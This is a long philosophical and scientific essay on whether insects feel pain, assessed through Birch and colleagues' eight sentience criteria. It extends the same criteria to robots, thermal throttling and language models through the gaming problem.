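The framework is meant to help people decide when to take precautions, and readers can easily read too much into its phrase "strong evidence". Fischer, Gottlieb and colleagues (2025) stress in *Defending and refining the Birch et al. (2021) precautionary framework* that nobody who uses the framework claims that meeting five criteria guarantees sentience, or even makes it more likely than not.

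Counting criteria also gives them all the same weight, although Birch and colleagues consider the eighth especially compelling and the first only a small part of any case. A more serious difficulty is that the criteria overlap. The third requires pathways connecting nociceptors to integrative brain regions, so any animal that meets it also meets the first (having nociceptors) and the second (having integrative brain regions), and gets three of the eight points.

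Overlap between the criteria affects how strong their combined evidence is. Suppose, for illustration, that someone starts out giving insects a 1 per cent chance of feeling pain, and that each criterion is twice as likely to hold in an animal that feels pain as in one that doesn't. Meeting six independent criteria would multiply the odds by 2⁶ = 64, from 1:99 to 64:99, which is a probability of about 39 per cent. If all six followed from one underlying feature, such as having a brain that coordinates behaviour, they would count as only one criterion, and the probability would rise to only about 2 per cent. The right figure is presumably somewhere between these two, but nobody has worked it out.

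Fischer and colleagues suggest giving the criteria different weights. A preference for painkillers might earn two points and associative learning one, with weak evidence earning a quarter of the points available. Birch and colleagues had decided against numerical weights because they would be partly arbitrary. Fischer and colleagues accept this, but argue that explicit numbers let people who disagree about the weights change them and see whether the conclusion changes.

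### The scores of six insect orders

Gibbons, Crump and colleagues (2022) applied the eight criteria to six insect orders, the large groups into which biologists divide insects, in *Can insects feel pain?*. They scored adults and juveniles separately because many insects' bodies and nervous systems change greatly as they grow up. Their review evaluated more than 300 studies, according to *Is it time for insect researchers to consider their subjects' welfare?* (Crump, Gibbons and colleagues, 2023).

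| Order | Criteria met by adults | Criteria met by juveniles |
|---|---|---|
| Diptera (flies and mosquitoes) | 6 | 3–4 |
| Blattodea (cockroaches and termites) | 6 | 3–4 |
| Hymenoptera (bees, wasps and ants) | 4 | Fewer than 3 |
| Lepidoptera (butterflies and moths) | 3–4 | 3–4, but only in the last stage before metamorphosis |
| Orthoptera (grasshoppers and crickets) | 3–4 | Fewer than 3 |
| Coleoptera (beetles) | Fewer than 3 | Fewer than 3 |

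Adult flies and cockroaches scored higher than true crabs. According to Fischer and colleagues, both orders met all four criteria on the nervous system and its chemistry, as well as the one on associative learning. Flies earned their sixth point for trade-offs, and cockroaches earned theirs for self-protection.

The cockroaches' sixth point looks doubtful. Gibbons, Pasquini and colleagues (2024), in *Noxious stimulation induces self-protective behavior in bumblebees*, mention a report that cockroaches groomed a puncture wound in the abdomen, but add that nobody had measured the grooming or compared it with a control. They call their experiment the first quantitative evidence of self-protection in insects. That is hard to reconcile with the high confidence two years earlier that cockroaches met the criterion. Cockroaches would still have five points without it, so their grade would not change.

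Four of each order's six points come from evidence about the nervous system and its chemistry, so the scores depend a good deal on how much that evidence should count. *Behavioural Indicators of Pain and Suffering in Arthropods* proposes a different list of six behavioural criteria. It keeps learning, trade-offs and care of a damaged body part, and adds anxiety, long-term changes in behaviour and shedding a limb to prevent further damage.

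Gibbons and colleagues found no good evidence that any insect failed a criterion, but nobody has tested most insects on most of the criteria. An animal can fail, and a sponge fails the first three criteria because it has no neurons. But the framework gives no points both when researchers looked for a feature and found it missing and when they never looked. Beetles score low mainly because researchers have studied them so little, and flies and cockroaches probably score higher partly because they are popular laboratory animals.

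### Painkillers

The evidence from drugs is weaker than the scores suggest. Crump and colleagues report that painkillers change insects' behaviour in ways consistent with pain, but the same drugs also affect movement and learning. Ireland (2025), in *Six-legged suffering*, notes that bees given ethanol are less likely to sting in response to an electric shock, and that cockroaches given morphine take longer to escape from high temperatures. Sedation alone could explain both results.

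Crump and colleagues think the evidence is better for drugs that reduce anxiety. One such drug, γ-oryzanol, makes fruit flies avoid light less, and researchers treat light avoidance as a sign of something like anxiety. Crump and colleagues say this isn't direct evidence of pain, though it may indicate some kind of experience.

Only one study has tested whether injured insects seek out a painkiller. In 2017, Groening and colleagues offered honeybees two feeders, one containing morphine, and injured bees took no more morphine than uninjured ones. Crump and colleagues reply that insects have no opioid receptors to detect morphine. They add that the bees had access to both feeders at once, so even an animal with the right receptors might not have connected the morphine feeder with the drug's later effects.

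These are good reasons not to count the result against pain in bees. However, if morphine cannot relieve pain in insects because they have no receptors for it, then the fact that cockroaches escape more slowly on morphine is not evidence of pain relief either. Fruit flies will drink ethanol and bees will take nicotine, but Ireland notes that the insects in those experiments were healthy. The criterion that Birch and colleagues find most compelling is therefore still almost untested in insects.

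### Bumblebees at heated feeders

Experiments on trade-offs are better tests for pain. Gibbons, Versace and colleagues (2022), in *Motivational trade-offs and modulation of nociception in bumblebees*, let bees choose between unheated feeders and feeders heated to 55 °C. The feeders held sugar water of different strengths, and the bees could tell them apart by colour. When the unheated feeders were very sweet, the bees avoided the heated ones. The less sweet the unheated feeders were, the more the bees fed from the heated ones.

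Suppose a bee weighs heat and sweetness on a common scale of value, and heating a feeder lowers its value by the equivalent of 15 percentage points of sugar (the numbers are invented). A heated feeder with 40 per cent sugar would then be worth the same as an unheated one with 25 per cent, so the bee should prefer it to an unheated feeder with 20 per cent sugar but not to one with 30 per cent. Real bees shifted their preference gradually rather than at a single point, as one would expect if they judged sweetness and heat imprecisely.

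The experiment used colours to test whether the taste of sugar merely suppresses a reflex to avoid heat, which Birch and colleagues would not accept as a trade-off. Crump and colleagues explain that the bees made similar choices when they had only the colours to go by, without sugar or heat. The bees must have been using memories of both the reward and the harm, and those memories depend on the brain.

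The evidence for trade-offs in flies is open to the same objection. The starved flies that Bodas and colleagues studied crossed the electrified strip because the smell of food suppressed their shock-sensitive neurons. This is a kind of integration, but it looks more like one signal inhibiting another than a comparison of values. The bees' learned choices are harder to explain this way.

None of this establishes that the comparison involves feelings. Crump and colleagues say that feelings of pleasure and pain plausibly serve as the common currency in humans, and the inference to bees depends on the same being true of them. In other experiments, an unexpected taste of sugar made bumblebees more willing to approach ambiguous cues. Some researchers took this as a sign of a positive emotion, but *Do Insects Have Emotions?* argues that the sugar may simply have increased the bees' motivation to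 feed.

### Grooming after a touch of heat

The grooming experiment by Gibbons, Pasquini and colleagues used 82 bumblebees from seven colonies. The researchers held each bee still. They touched one antenna with a soldering iron heated to 65 °C in 30 bees and with an unheated one in 28, and did not touch the antennae of the other 24. Then they recorded each bee's grooming for 25 minutes. They chose a temperature that does no lasting damage if the contact is brief, so the bees were not tending wounds in the usual sense.

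In the first two minutes, bees touched with the hot iron groomed that antenna for an average of 6.65 seconds and the other antenna for 0.75 seconds. For bees touched with the unheated iron, the averages were 1.19 and 0.55 seconds, a difference that was not statistically significant. Over the full 25 minutes, bees groomed the touched antenna much more than the other (about 18 seconds, compared with 2), but it made no difference whether the iron had been hot.

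The specific effect of heat was therefore about five extra seconds of grooming, soon after the touch. Individual bees varied a great deal, and after the researchers corrected for multiple tests, the first two minutes were the only analysed period with a significant effect. Gibbons and colleagues note that other invertebrates also groom mostly in the first few minutes after harm. They suspect that the stress of handling and isolation made their bees groom less than they would have in the nest. They argue that adult Hymenoptera now meet a fifth criterion, which raises the evidence for the group from "substantial" to "strong".

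A team at the University of Sydney has since run a similar test on house crickets with a better design. According to the preprint, *Flexible Self-Protection as Evidence of Pain-Like States in House Crickets*, the experiment was fully blinded, and each cricket received the hot touch, the unheated touch and no touch, so the researchers could compare its responses to all three. They also ran the test under lower and higher stress. The journal version appeared on 13 May 2026, according to Smithsonian magazine's *Can Insects Feel Pain?*

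Crickets of both sexes were about twice as likely to groom the antenna after a hot touch as after an unheated touch or no touch, according to ScienceAlert's *Crickets Respond to Injuries in a Way That Suggests They Feel Pain*. In Down To Earth's *370 billion crickets are farmed for food every year*, the researchers write that the grooming was strongest at first and tapered off over several minutes, and that crickets groomed both antennae equally after a gentle touch. The researchers say that crickets now meet five of the eight criteria, according to VICE's *Scientists Have New Sympathy for Crickets. Reptiles Disagree*.

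A different laboratory found the same behavior in a species from a different order, which makes it much more likely that insects direct grooming at a heated antenna. It is less clear that such grooming requires more than a reflex. *Grooming Behavior as a Mechanism of Insect Disease Defense* describes experiments in which locusts still made complete, aimed scratches after researchers cut the nerve cord's connection to the brain. Headless flies can do this too. These insects were responding to irritation of the body surface, not heat, but they show that an insect can direct its legs to the right place without input from its brain.

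A response can pass through the brain and still be a reflex. People blink when something touches the eye, for example, and that reflex runs through the brainstem. The grooming that Gibbons and colleagues saw in bees could therefore be a reflex, even though they are right that it must involve the brain, because nerves from the antenna run directly there. The gradual tapering in crickets does not rule out a reflex either, because a nociceptive signal that faded over several minutes would produce the same pattern. Gibbons and colleagues themselves suggest that the bees' grooming may have stopped after two minutes because the nociceptive processing had stopped.

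A test used on prawns could also be useful for insects. *Potential Pain in Fish and Decapods* describes an experiment in which prawns groomed an antenna treated with an irritating chemical, but groomed it less if the researchers had first applied benzocaine, a local anaesthetic. The anaesthetic did not significantly reduce rubbing after a pinch. In bees or crickets, the same test could confirm that the grooming depends on signals from the antenna. It could not show whether the animal feels anything, because a local anaesthetic stops the signal before it reaches the brain and so removes nociception along with any pain.

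### Insects that carry on after injury

In 1984, the entomologist C. H. Eisemann and colleagues published a review that became the standard case against insect pain. They reported that an insect with a crushed foot keeps using the leg with as much force as before, and that a locust kept feeding while a mantis ate it. Ireland lists other cases that sceptics still cite: ants that walk on broken legs, male mantids that keep mating while the female eats them, and insects that keep feeding while the food spills out of their opened guts. There are also anecdotes of injured cockroaches eating their own exposed organs.

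These cases matter because the insects resemble people with congenital analgesia, who do not rest or guard an injured part.

Crump and colleagues reply that the report about the crushed foot was an anecdote and that Eisemann's team never measured the force. They also argue that the insects may have been suppressing a response to injury, as soldiers sometimes do in battle. Meghan Barrett, a biologist whose arguments Ireland summarises, adds that people report such cases because they are striking. She says that far more studies find that injured insects become less active. She doubts that a broken leg means the same to an ant as to a human, since the ant weighs a few milligrams and has five other legs.

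Other research supports the claim that injury changes how insects behave. Khuong and colleagues found lasting hypersensitivity in flies with an amputated leg, and *Chronic pain-like responses revealed by allodynia and hyperalgesia in the ant* reports comparable effects in the ant *Lasius niger*. Allodynia is a defensive response to something normally harmless, and hyperalgesia is an exaggerated response to something harmful. Neither effect adds to an ant's score, because the eight criteria exclude sensitisation, but both are evidence against the idea that insects are indifferent to injury.

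The 1984 review has also turned out to be wrong on two points. It claimed that insects have no nociceptors, but Faunalytics' *It's Time To Stop Assuming That Insects Don't Feel Pain* notes that researchers have since found several kinds. The review also accepted that insects have opioid receptors, though it argued that this was poor evidence of pain. Later research found that insects don't have these receptors.

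A cockroach that eats its own organs may be responding to the taste of food without recognising that the organs are part of its body. This would show that it perceives its body incompletely, but not that it lacks feeling. Organs are also poorly suited to testing for pain. In humans, stretching the gut hurts but cutting it causes little pain, and nobody has shown that an insect's exposed gut has nociceptors.

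The replies are good arguments against the conclusion that no insect ever feels pain, but they explain the particular cases less well. A soldier's pain usually returns once the danger has passed, so if insects suppress pain in the same way, an insect that walks normally on a crushed foot should start to protect it later, in safe surroundings. Researchers could test this by leaving injured insects undisturbed in a nest. Without such a test, suppression is only a possible explanation of the 1984 cases. Insects may also respond strongly to heat and hardly at all to crushing, in which case both sides have been wrong to generalise from the injuries they studied.

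### Learning in a single ganglion

Flies and cockroaches get one of their points for associative learning, for which there is plenty of behavioural evidence. According to *Behavioural Indicators of Pain and Suffering in Arthropods*, fruit flies learn to avoid an odour after a single pairing with shock. They can also learn through trace conditioning, in which a gap separates the odour from the shock, so the fly has to retain some memory of the odour. Some insects can reverse what they have learned when the experimenter swaps which cue predicts harm.

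An experiment with headless cockroaches suggests that the simpler forms of learning are weaker evidence of pain than they appear. In 1962, the zoologist Adrian Horridge suspended the insects in pairs. One received a shock to its leg whenever the leg dropped below a certain height, and the other, wired to the first, received the same shocks wherever its own leg was. The first came to hold its leg up. When both could later avoid shocks by raising the leg, the first did better.

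Later researchers reduced the preparation to a leg and a single ganglion, a cluster of about 1,000 neurons. They again found that the leg learned to avoid shocks more slowly if it had earlier received shocks it could not avoid. This resembles learned helplessness, which psychologists first described in dogs that had received inescapable shocks and later failed to escape shocks even when they could. Researchers came to use the effect as a model of depression, though few people would attribute depression to a cockroach's leg.

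The leg and its ganglion learn a new way to avoid harm through reinforcement, which is almost exactly what the second half of the seventh criterion describes. Defenders of the criteria have two replies. One is that the criteria work as a set, and an isolated ganglion would fail the second and third because it has no brain regions that combine the senses. The other is that some kinds of learning are better evidence than others. Birch and colleagues note that simple associative learning can occur unconsciously in humans, and that trace conditioning and reversal learning have stronger links to sentience. The stricter version of the seventh criterion that Crump and colleagues published in 2023 no longer counts the simplest form of associative learning, in which a single cue overlaps in time with the harm.

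Fischer and colleagues cite cats that still show basic associative learning after the removal of the upper parts of the brain, and nobody concludes from this that intact cats feel no pain. Similarly, what a ganglion can do alone doesn't settle whether an intact cockroach feels anything. But if a ganglion can learn this way without feeling, then finding the same kind of learning in a whole insect should raise the probability of pain only slightly.

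### From a few species to an order

The scores apply to whole orders, but researchers have tested only a few species in each. Birch and colleagues defend this by comparison with mammals. They argue that much of the evidence for sentience in mammals comes from the laboratory rat, and that it would be absurd to call sentience unknown in every untested mammal species.

The comparison is partly fair, but mammals' brains are more alike in structure than those of some insects. Fischer and colleagues observe that most of the data on Hymenoptera come from fairly large, social bees and wasps, whereas most species in the order are tiny, solitary parasitic wasps. All Hymenoptera may be able to weigh avoiding heat against getting sugar, or the ability may be limited to insects that forage for a colony.

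They suggest treating each feature according to its evolutionary history. For example, nobody has studied nociceptors in fleas, so fleas get a very low confidence rating on the first criterion. But the genes involved are ancient, and no insect studied so far lacks them entirely, so fleas very probably have them too. Other features evolve and disappear quickly. In one subfamily of bees, highly social life evolved three times and disappeared as many as twelve. If flexible self-protection were like that, a result from bumblebees would be a poor guide even to other bees.

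The score also depends on how broadly one pools the evidence. According to Fischer and colleagues, insects would meet seven of the eight criteria if treated as a single class. But that total combines evidence from different insects, such as grooming in bees or cockroaches and anatomy in flies, and no one kind of insect has been shown to meet seven.

### From markers to experience

Even a perfect score from a single species would not settle whether it feels pain. Fischer and colleagues discuss a challenge to the criteria based on systems most people consider unconscious: spinal cords cut off from the brain, plants and single-celled organisms, unconscious humans, and mammals or birds without the upper parts of the brain. Unconscious humans still have nociceptors, integrative brain regions and the pathways between them, and painkillers still change their responses to harm. They therefore meet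 the first four criteria, which make up most of the score for flies and cockroaches. Rats without the upper parts of the brain show flexible self-protection.

One can answer that an unconscious person is a sentient being whose sentience is temporarily suspended. Meeting the first four criteria is evidence that an animal has the equipment for feeling, and someone under anaesthetic still has that equipment. This is a reasonable defence of the criteria as evidence about an animal's capacities, but it also means that the equipment can be present, and partly working, without producing any feeling.

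Ireland describes Birch's proposal for getting beyond checklists. Experimenters can "mask" a stimulus so that a person processes it without being aware of it. Some abilities survive masking, while others may depend on awareness. If researchers found a cluster of abilities that depend on awareness in humans, they could test whether masking switches the same abilities on and off together in bees. Birch argues that a positive result would be stronger evidence of consciousness than any single marker, or any checklist whose items haven't been shown to occur together.

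The method would partly address the problem of overlap, because it would test whether the markers vary together instead of assuming that they add up. It would also exclude abilities that humans can exercise unconsciously, which appear to include the simplest kinds of learning. But the evidence linking the cluster to experience would still come entirely from humans, who can say whether they noticed the stimulus. Applying that link to bees assumes that the same abilities depend on experience in a brain that evolved separately from ours for more than 500 million years.

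## Machines that pass the same tests

Birch and colleagues wrote their eight criteria for animals, so on a strict reading machines fail all of them by definition. A fairer reading replaces "animal" with "system" and "brain" with "central processor", and leaves the rest of the wording unchanged.

### Scoring a laptop and a robot

On this reading, a laptop running the power allocator meets the first criterion, nociceptors, because its temperature sensor responds to harmful heat. The second criterion requires a region that combines different senses. The kernel combines readings from several thermal zones, but they are all temperatures, so the laptop meets this criterion only if two temperature sensors count as two senses. If they do, it also meets the third criterion, because wiring connects the sensors to the processor.

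A laptop fails on chemical modulation, because no drug changes how it throttles. Feeding the kernel a false low temperature is a little like numbing a limb, but it removes the signal of harm altogether. The laptop also fails on trade-offs, because its total power allowance depends on temperature however important the work is. On self-protection, the kernel can slow the component that is too hot, so it detects where the heat is. Calling this guarding or tending is a stretch, though, because slowing down is how the laptop avoids the damage in the first place. The governor learns no associations, and there is no painkiller for it to value.

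The laptop meets one criterion on a strict count and four on a loose count. Meeting one is graded "sentience unknown or unlikely", while meeting four is graded "substantial evidence", the same grade Gibbons and colleagues gave bees in 2022.

Some of the unmet criteria would be easy to satisfy. Suppose a programmer sets a penalty of 10 points for each degree above 85 °C and assigns 30 points to a video call and 5 to rendering a holiday film. A governor that lets the chip warm up until the penalty equals the value of the work would allow 88 °C for the call and 85.5 °C for the film. This would take a few lines of code and would weigh harm against reward on a common scale, as the fifth criterion requires.

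Robots come closer without any such additions. Sharkey surveys several machines with pain-like behaviour. In 2017, Kuehn and Haddadin gave a robot arm an "artificial robot nervous system" that turned collisions into spiking signals. Faster spikes produced a stronger protective response. In 2022, Feng and Zeng tested Nao, a small humanoid robot. A black object hit its arm and bent its elbow, which activated a "pain" module in its neural network. The network linked the sight of the object to the blow, so the robot could avoid the object the next time its camera detected it.

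The table compares the laptop with a hypothetical robot that combines these abilities, guards its damaged parts, trades safety against reward and learns from a signal its designers call "discomfort".

| Criterion | Throttling laptop | Imagined robot |
|---|---|---|
| Nociceptors | Met literally | Met literally, by sensors that detect damaging collisions |
| Integrative brain regions | Only by stretching "senses" | Met literally, by a network that combines touch and vision |
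| Connecting pathways | Only by the same stretch | Met literally |
| Chemical modulation | Not met | Not met |
| Motivational trade-offs | Not met | Met literally |
| Flexible self-protection | Only by stretching "guard" | Met literally |
| Associative learning | Not met | Met literally |
| Valuing painkillers when injured | Not met | Only by stretching "painkiller" to cover a place where the discomfort signal stops |

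The robot meets six criteria, as many as adult flies and cockroaches, and would earn the grade "strong evidence". It is a composite of several machines, but each ability exists in at least one of them, and there is no obvious obstacle to combining them.

Sharkey concludes instead that robots meet few of the scientific criteria for pain. She takes the criteria to require an actual nervous system, so the imagined robot would lose its first three points and keep the three for behaviour. A robot's score therefore depends largely on whether a brain has to be biological, and the list of criteria includes no reason why it should.

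### Adamo's argument from robots

Few people believe that existing robots feel pain. Adamo uses this to cast doubt on insects, in an argument she made in 2016 and developed in 2019:

1. The usual explanation of what pain is for is that it helps animals choose well instead of reacting by reflex.
2. Robots and simulated characters make the same kinds of choice, including some that researchers have taken as signs of feeling in insects.
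3. These machines feel nothing.
4. Feeling would cost an insect extra neurons or extra connections between them.
5. When two designs work equally well, evolution favours the cheaper one.

She concludes that insects probably have the cheaper design, without feeling.

One of the robots Adamo cites, from a 2010 paper by Parisi and Petrosino, had two goals, to feed and to survive. It normally accepted low-quality food, but when it detected signs of an artificial predator, it accepted only high-quality food. Adamo compares this to an experiment in which honeybees became more likely to reject ambiguous stimuli after researchers shook them. Some scientists interpreted the bees' behavior as an emotional response.

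Ames and colleagues described another such machine in 2012, a robotic rat. They programmed it to register "discomfort" when wet and tested it in a Morris water maze, a pool in which a rat has to find a platform hidden under the surface. The robot learned to solve the maze as laboratory rats do, with the end of the discomfort as its only reward. Fruit flies similarly learn to approach an odour that coincides with the end of a shock.

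Adamo also mentions characters in the video game *Fallout 4* that limp and guard their wounds after simulated damage. This example is weaker because a game can play a limping animation when a character's health score falls, and the limp doesn't need to protect anything. The robotic rat's behaviour at least serves the function that discomfort is supposed to serve in a real rat.

For the fourth step, Adamo asks how many neurons even a minimal experience of pain would need. About 30 neurons generate two of the rhythms in a lobster's digestive tract, and she thinks feeling is unlikely to take only two or three times as many. Even 100 extra neurons would add 0.1 per cent to a fruit fly's brain, which has about 100,000. She calculates that each added neuron is proportionally about a million times more of a burden for a fly than for a human. The neurons could also do other work, which would reduce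 the burden, but computer models suggest that a network performs worse as its neurons take on more tasks.

Nobody knows how many neurons feeling requires, and Adamo accepts that research on humans does not reveal the minimum. The figure of 100 is meant to show that feeling would burden an insect even if it required very few neurons, but it does not show that the burden would be too great. A modest benefit could outweigh an increase of 0.1 per cent, so the argument relies mainly on the claim that feeling brings an insect no benefit.

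### Objections to the argument

The same reasoning seems to apply to birds and mammals. If a robotic rat can solve the maze without feeling, real rats should also have evolved to solve it without feeling, because that would take less energy. The problem with this reasoning is clearest in humans, who certainly feel pain although their neurons also use a lot of energy. Perhaps pain does something for people that robots cannot yet do, or processing that people need anyway produces feeling without using extra energy, or the more efficient design never evolved. Any of these explanations could also apply to insects.

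In an interview about invertebrate consciousness, Adamo said that mammals have brain areas devoted to producing emotions, such as the amygdala. She said that insects have no amygdala, and that it may be impossible to discover whether another part of their brain has the same function. Feeling would also take up a larger share of an insect's resources than a mammal's, so she has some reason to treat the two differently. But this doesn't explain what mammals gain from feeling. If a mouse could do just as well without it, evolution should have favoured unfeeling mice too, unless the resources saved were too small to affect survival.

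The interviewer also asked whether insects' evolutionary relationship to humans makes them more likely than robots to be conscious. Adamo replied that robots are a proof of concept that behaviour which looks like pain can occur without it. She rejected the idea that only living things can have emotions, comparing it to vitalism, the discredited theory that organisms contain a special life force. She said a robot could have feelings if its artificial network had functionally the same kinds of connection that produce emotions in humans. Designers could even give the robot circuits just for emotion, since they would not need to save resources as evolution does.

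This answer makes her third step somewhat harder to defend. If the right connections would make a robot feel, her confidence that existing robots feel nothing has to come from knowing that they lack those connections. But she said in the same interview that nobody knows how humans generate emotions. It is still reasonable to doubt that a robot with a number labelled "discomfort" has anything like the relevant circuits, but that doubt is based on the robot's simplicity and weakens as robots become more complex.

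A functionalist would object to the fourth step, which treats feeling as something evolution adds to the processing that controls behaviour. For a functionalist, pain *is* a state with a certain role in that processing, so an animal with the right processing needs nothing more to feel pain. Farnsworth and Elwood (2023) take this view in *Why it hurts*. They deny that a brain needs an extra "experience-generating processor" and hold that an experience is simply what it is like for an animal to be in a particular state.

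Adamo can reply that in recordings from human brains, pain seems to arise only when a wider network joins the early activity, so feeling in humans does seem to involve additional neurons. But that network also combines information about harm with memory and emotion. This function may be useful enough to justify the additional neurons, with feeling as part of the result. The dispute is then about whether insect brains do enough of this combining.

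### A use for pain

Farnsworth and Elwood also challenge the claim that pain brings no benefit. They agree with Adamo that a simple animal following fixed rules of the form "in state S, do X" gains nothing from pain, because the rule already produces the right response. They argue that pain becomes useful when an animal chooses among many options by predicting the result of each. Such an animal needs a common scale for comparing an injury with a meal or a mate. Pain gives the injury a high priority on that scale but still lets the animal do something more urgent.

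Farnsworth and Elwood call this ability anticipatory behavioural autonomy, and they look for it in how animals handle new situations. In one experiment, land hermit crabs walked along a corridor with obstacles that could catch their shells. When researchers attached plastic plates to the shells, making the corridor harder to get through, the crabs turned their shells further on the first attempt, before the plates had hit anything. In another experiment, 61 of 123 hermit crabs left their shells after an electric shock, and 29 of those groomed the shocked part of the abdomen. A few tried to climb the chamber wall, and most of the 61 later went back into their shells. Farnsworth and Elwood also cite the bumblebees at heated feeders.

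Farnsworth and Elwood also don't think the system would need many neurons. They point to an artificial network of only 70 units that learned to solve a double T-shaped maze. If each unit can be on or off, 70 units have 2⁷⁰ possible states, or about 10²¹. By the same calculation, 1,000 neurons, about one per cent of a fly's total, would have 2¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 10³⁰¹. A small brain therefore has room for a great many internal states, though this doesn't show that any of them is felt.

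But computers can do the same thing. A chess program predicts the results of many possible moves, scores them on a single scale and picks the best, often in positions its programmers never foresaw. Farnsworth and Elwood themselves cite artificial agents that perform better when simulated emotions guide their choices. They would say that a chess program lacks a model of its own body and the hormones that spread an emotional state through an animal. But an engineer could give a robot a model of its body and a signal that affects all of its behaviour at once. Farnsworth and Elwood would then have to accept that the robot feels pain or explain what else is missing. They have found a plausible function for pain, but a system without feelings could perform it too.

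### The gaming problem

Even if a robot and a bee behave identically, their behaviour may not be equally good evidence of sentience. One reason is what the philosophers Kristin Andrews and Jonathan Birch call the gaming problem, in an *Aeon* essay also carried by York University's news site, YFile (2023). A system can game a marker without intending to deceive anyone. It only has to reproduce the marker by imitating humans, without having the feeling that the marker normally indicates.

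One example is a robotic patient at Imperial College London. When a trainee doctor presses on its abdomen, the robot shows a facial expression of pain that depends on how hard the trainee presses. The expressions help trainees learn how much force to use. The robot only has to register pressure and display an expression modelled on a typical human one, but a visitor who knew nothing about the project might think it was suffering.

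Birch (2024), in *The Edge of Sentience*, compares the gaming of sentience criteria to a problem he found when he managed a small charity's money and looked for investments free of fossil fuels. Some funds used criteria to exclude the companies with the largest reserves, yet still had multinational oil and gas companies among their biggest holdings, because those companies knew the criteria and had found ways to satisfy them. The criteria had been a reasonable guide until companies had a reason to satisfy them for their own sake.

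Bayes' rule, which gives the probability of a hypothesis after new evidence, shows how much difference this makes. The following numbers are illustrative. Suppose someone gives an animal a 0.10 chance of feeling pain and then sees it guard an injury. Suppose also that guarding occurs in 80 per cent of animals that feel pain and 20 per cent of those that do not, so that it is four times likelier with pain than without. Then:

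*P*(pain | guarding) = (0.8 × 0.10) ÷ (0.8 × 0.10 + 0.2 × 0.90) = 0.08 ÷ 0.26 ≈ 0.31

Now take a robot with the same starting probability, whose engineers made sure that it would guard its injuries whether or not it felt anything:

*P*(pain | guarding) = (1 × 0.10) ÷ (1 × 0.10 + 1 × 0.90) = 0.10

The probability has tripled for the animal and stayed the same for the robot. If the engineers had built in all eight markers in this way, the robot's probability would still be 0.10. It would not be zero, because gaming removes a reason to believe that a machine feels pain without giving a reason to believe that it doesn't.

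Often nobody is sure whether a designer built a marker in. Suppose there is a 90 per cent chance that the engineers ensured the robot would show guarding, and a 10 per cent chance that they left guarding to arise as it might in an animal. The probability of guarding is then 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.8 = 0.98 if the robot feels pain, and 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.92 if it doesn't. Observing guarding therefore raises the probability that the robot feels pain only from 0.10 to about 0.11.

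The robotic rat is harder to classify than the robotic patient. Ames and colleagues chose its discomfort signal, but it learned its own way through the maze and did not copy human expressions of pain. Birch thinks the gaming problem is most serious for systems trained on large amounts of human text, images or video, and affects other machines to varying degrees. He sees no gaming problem in an exact neuron-by-neuron copy of an animal's brain, and would take its behaviour as seriously as the animal's. He also thinks that artificial agents could become serious candidates for sentience if they evolved the same pattern of markers as animals. So his objection depends on how a machine acquired its behaviour.

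### Whether evolution also designed the markers

One might reply that evolution shaped the insect's behaviour just as engineers designed the robot's. Natural selection favours animals that protect their injuries, so a bee might groom a burnt antenna whether or not it felt anything. If the robot's guarding is no evidence of feeling because engineers designed it, the bee's grooming should be no evidence either.

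The reply fails against gaming in the strict sense, because evolution did not select bees for convincing humans that they feel pain. In an interview for IEEE Spectrum's *Worry About Sentient AI*, Birch makes the same point about a mouse, which nobody suspects of knowing what persuades people and using that knowledge to convince them.

Evolution can produce displays of injury in animals that aren't hurt. A killdeer, a North American plover, drags its wing as if it were broken to lure predators away from its nest. This isn't evidence that the wing hurts, because selection favoured the display for its effect on predators. A similar explanation doesn't work for a bee grooming its antenna, because the grooming is useful whether or not it fools another animal.

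The reply is stronger if it compares evolution with the engineers who designed thermal throttling. The engineers wanted to protect a chip, and selection favours insects that protect their bodies. Either process could produce protective behaviour without feeling. Andrews and Birch argue in YFile that when an animal shows a long and varied list of markers, the best explanation is that it is sentient, not that it knew the list and imitated it. Adamo offers a third explanation, that the behaviour evolved because it was useful and works without feeling. In Bayesian terms, she is claiming that an insect is nearly as likely to show the markers without pain as with it.

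The strength of the evidence from an insect's behaviour depends on how often feeling evolves as a way to avoid harm. It did so at least once, in the lineage that led to humans, whereas no engineer is known to have built a machine that feels. This is a reason to give an insect's behaviour more weight than a robot's, but a limited one, because insects may have evolved to avoid harm without feeling.

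### Danaher and Sharkey on equivalent behaviour

Danaher rejects this kind of appeal to how a system came about. On his ethical behaviourism, as Sharkey describes it, roughly equivalent behaviour is enough for moral status. To support this, he imagines someone who discovers that their loving spouse is an alien from the Andromeda galaxy. The spouse has behaved the same way throughout the marriage, and Danaher thinks it would be cruel to deny the spouse moral status because of what they are made of.

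Under Danaher's principle, a robot that behaved like a dog in enough situations would have the moral status of a dog, and one that behaved like a fly would have the moral status of a fly. The principle therefore cannot settle the parity argument unless we first decide whether flies have moral status.

Sharkey objects that Danaher does not say who should judge whether two beings are equivalent, in how many situations or over what period. She also thinks that observing behaviour isn't enough, and contrasts his approach with Braithwaite and Sneddon's experiments on trout, which also tested how a drug that relieves pain in humans changed the fish's behaviour. The researchers injected one group with bee venom, one with vinegar and one with harmless saline, and handled a fourth without injecting it. The fish given venom or vinegar seemed distressed and reacted abnormally to changes in their tank,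 and morphine reversed both effects. Some biologists still attribute the results to nociception.

Sharkey's preferred method can be gamed too, because an engineer could program a robot to calm down when it receives a signal labelled "morphine". The drug test is informative in trout because morphine acts on a system that fish share with humans and that nobody designed to pass the test. Danaher's example is weaker for the same reason. Nothing in his story suggests that anyone designed the alien to imitate a loving spouse. If a company had trained a machine to do that, many people would feel less sure about it, even if its behaviour was just as convincing. The philosopher Jilles Smids, whom Sharkey cites, similarly argues that when a robot dog acts as if it is in pain, the more likely explanation is that someone designed it to.

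The gaming problem does not support Sharkey's stronger conclusion that robots cannot feel pain without a nervous system and a living body. It concerns only how much an observer can learn from a machine's behaviour. Danaher calls the demand for a biological body an unjustifiable prejudice. He is right that the demand needs an argument, but he can reject the demand and still accept that a robot's origins affect what its behaviour is evidence of.

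### Language models that avoid stipulated pain

Language models are the clearest case of gaming, because they learn to produce text from enormous amounts of human writing, much of it about feelings. In *Can LLMs make trade-offs involving stipulated pain and pleasure states?* (2024), Keeling, Street and colleagues, including Birch, tested a version of the trade-off criterion on them. They told the models to score as many points as possible in a simple game, but said that the highest-scoring option came with pain of a stated intensity. Some models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, mostly chose the points in at least one version of the game until the stated pain or pleasure passed a threshold, and then mostly gave them up. Others, including Gemini 1.5 Pro, avoided even the mildest pain. The trade-offs resemble those bumblebees made at heated feeders, although the bees met real heat and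 the models only read a sentence about pain. People often write about giving up rewards to avoid severe pain, so a model that had learned this pattern could make the same choices without feeling anything.

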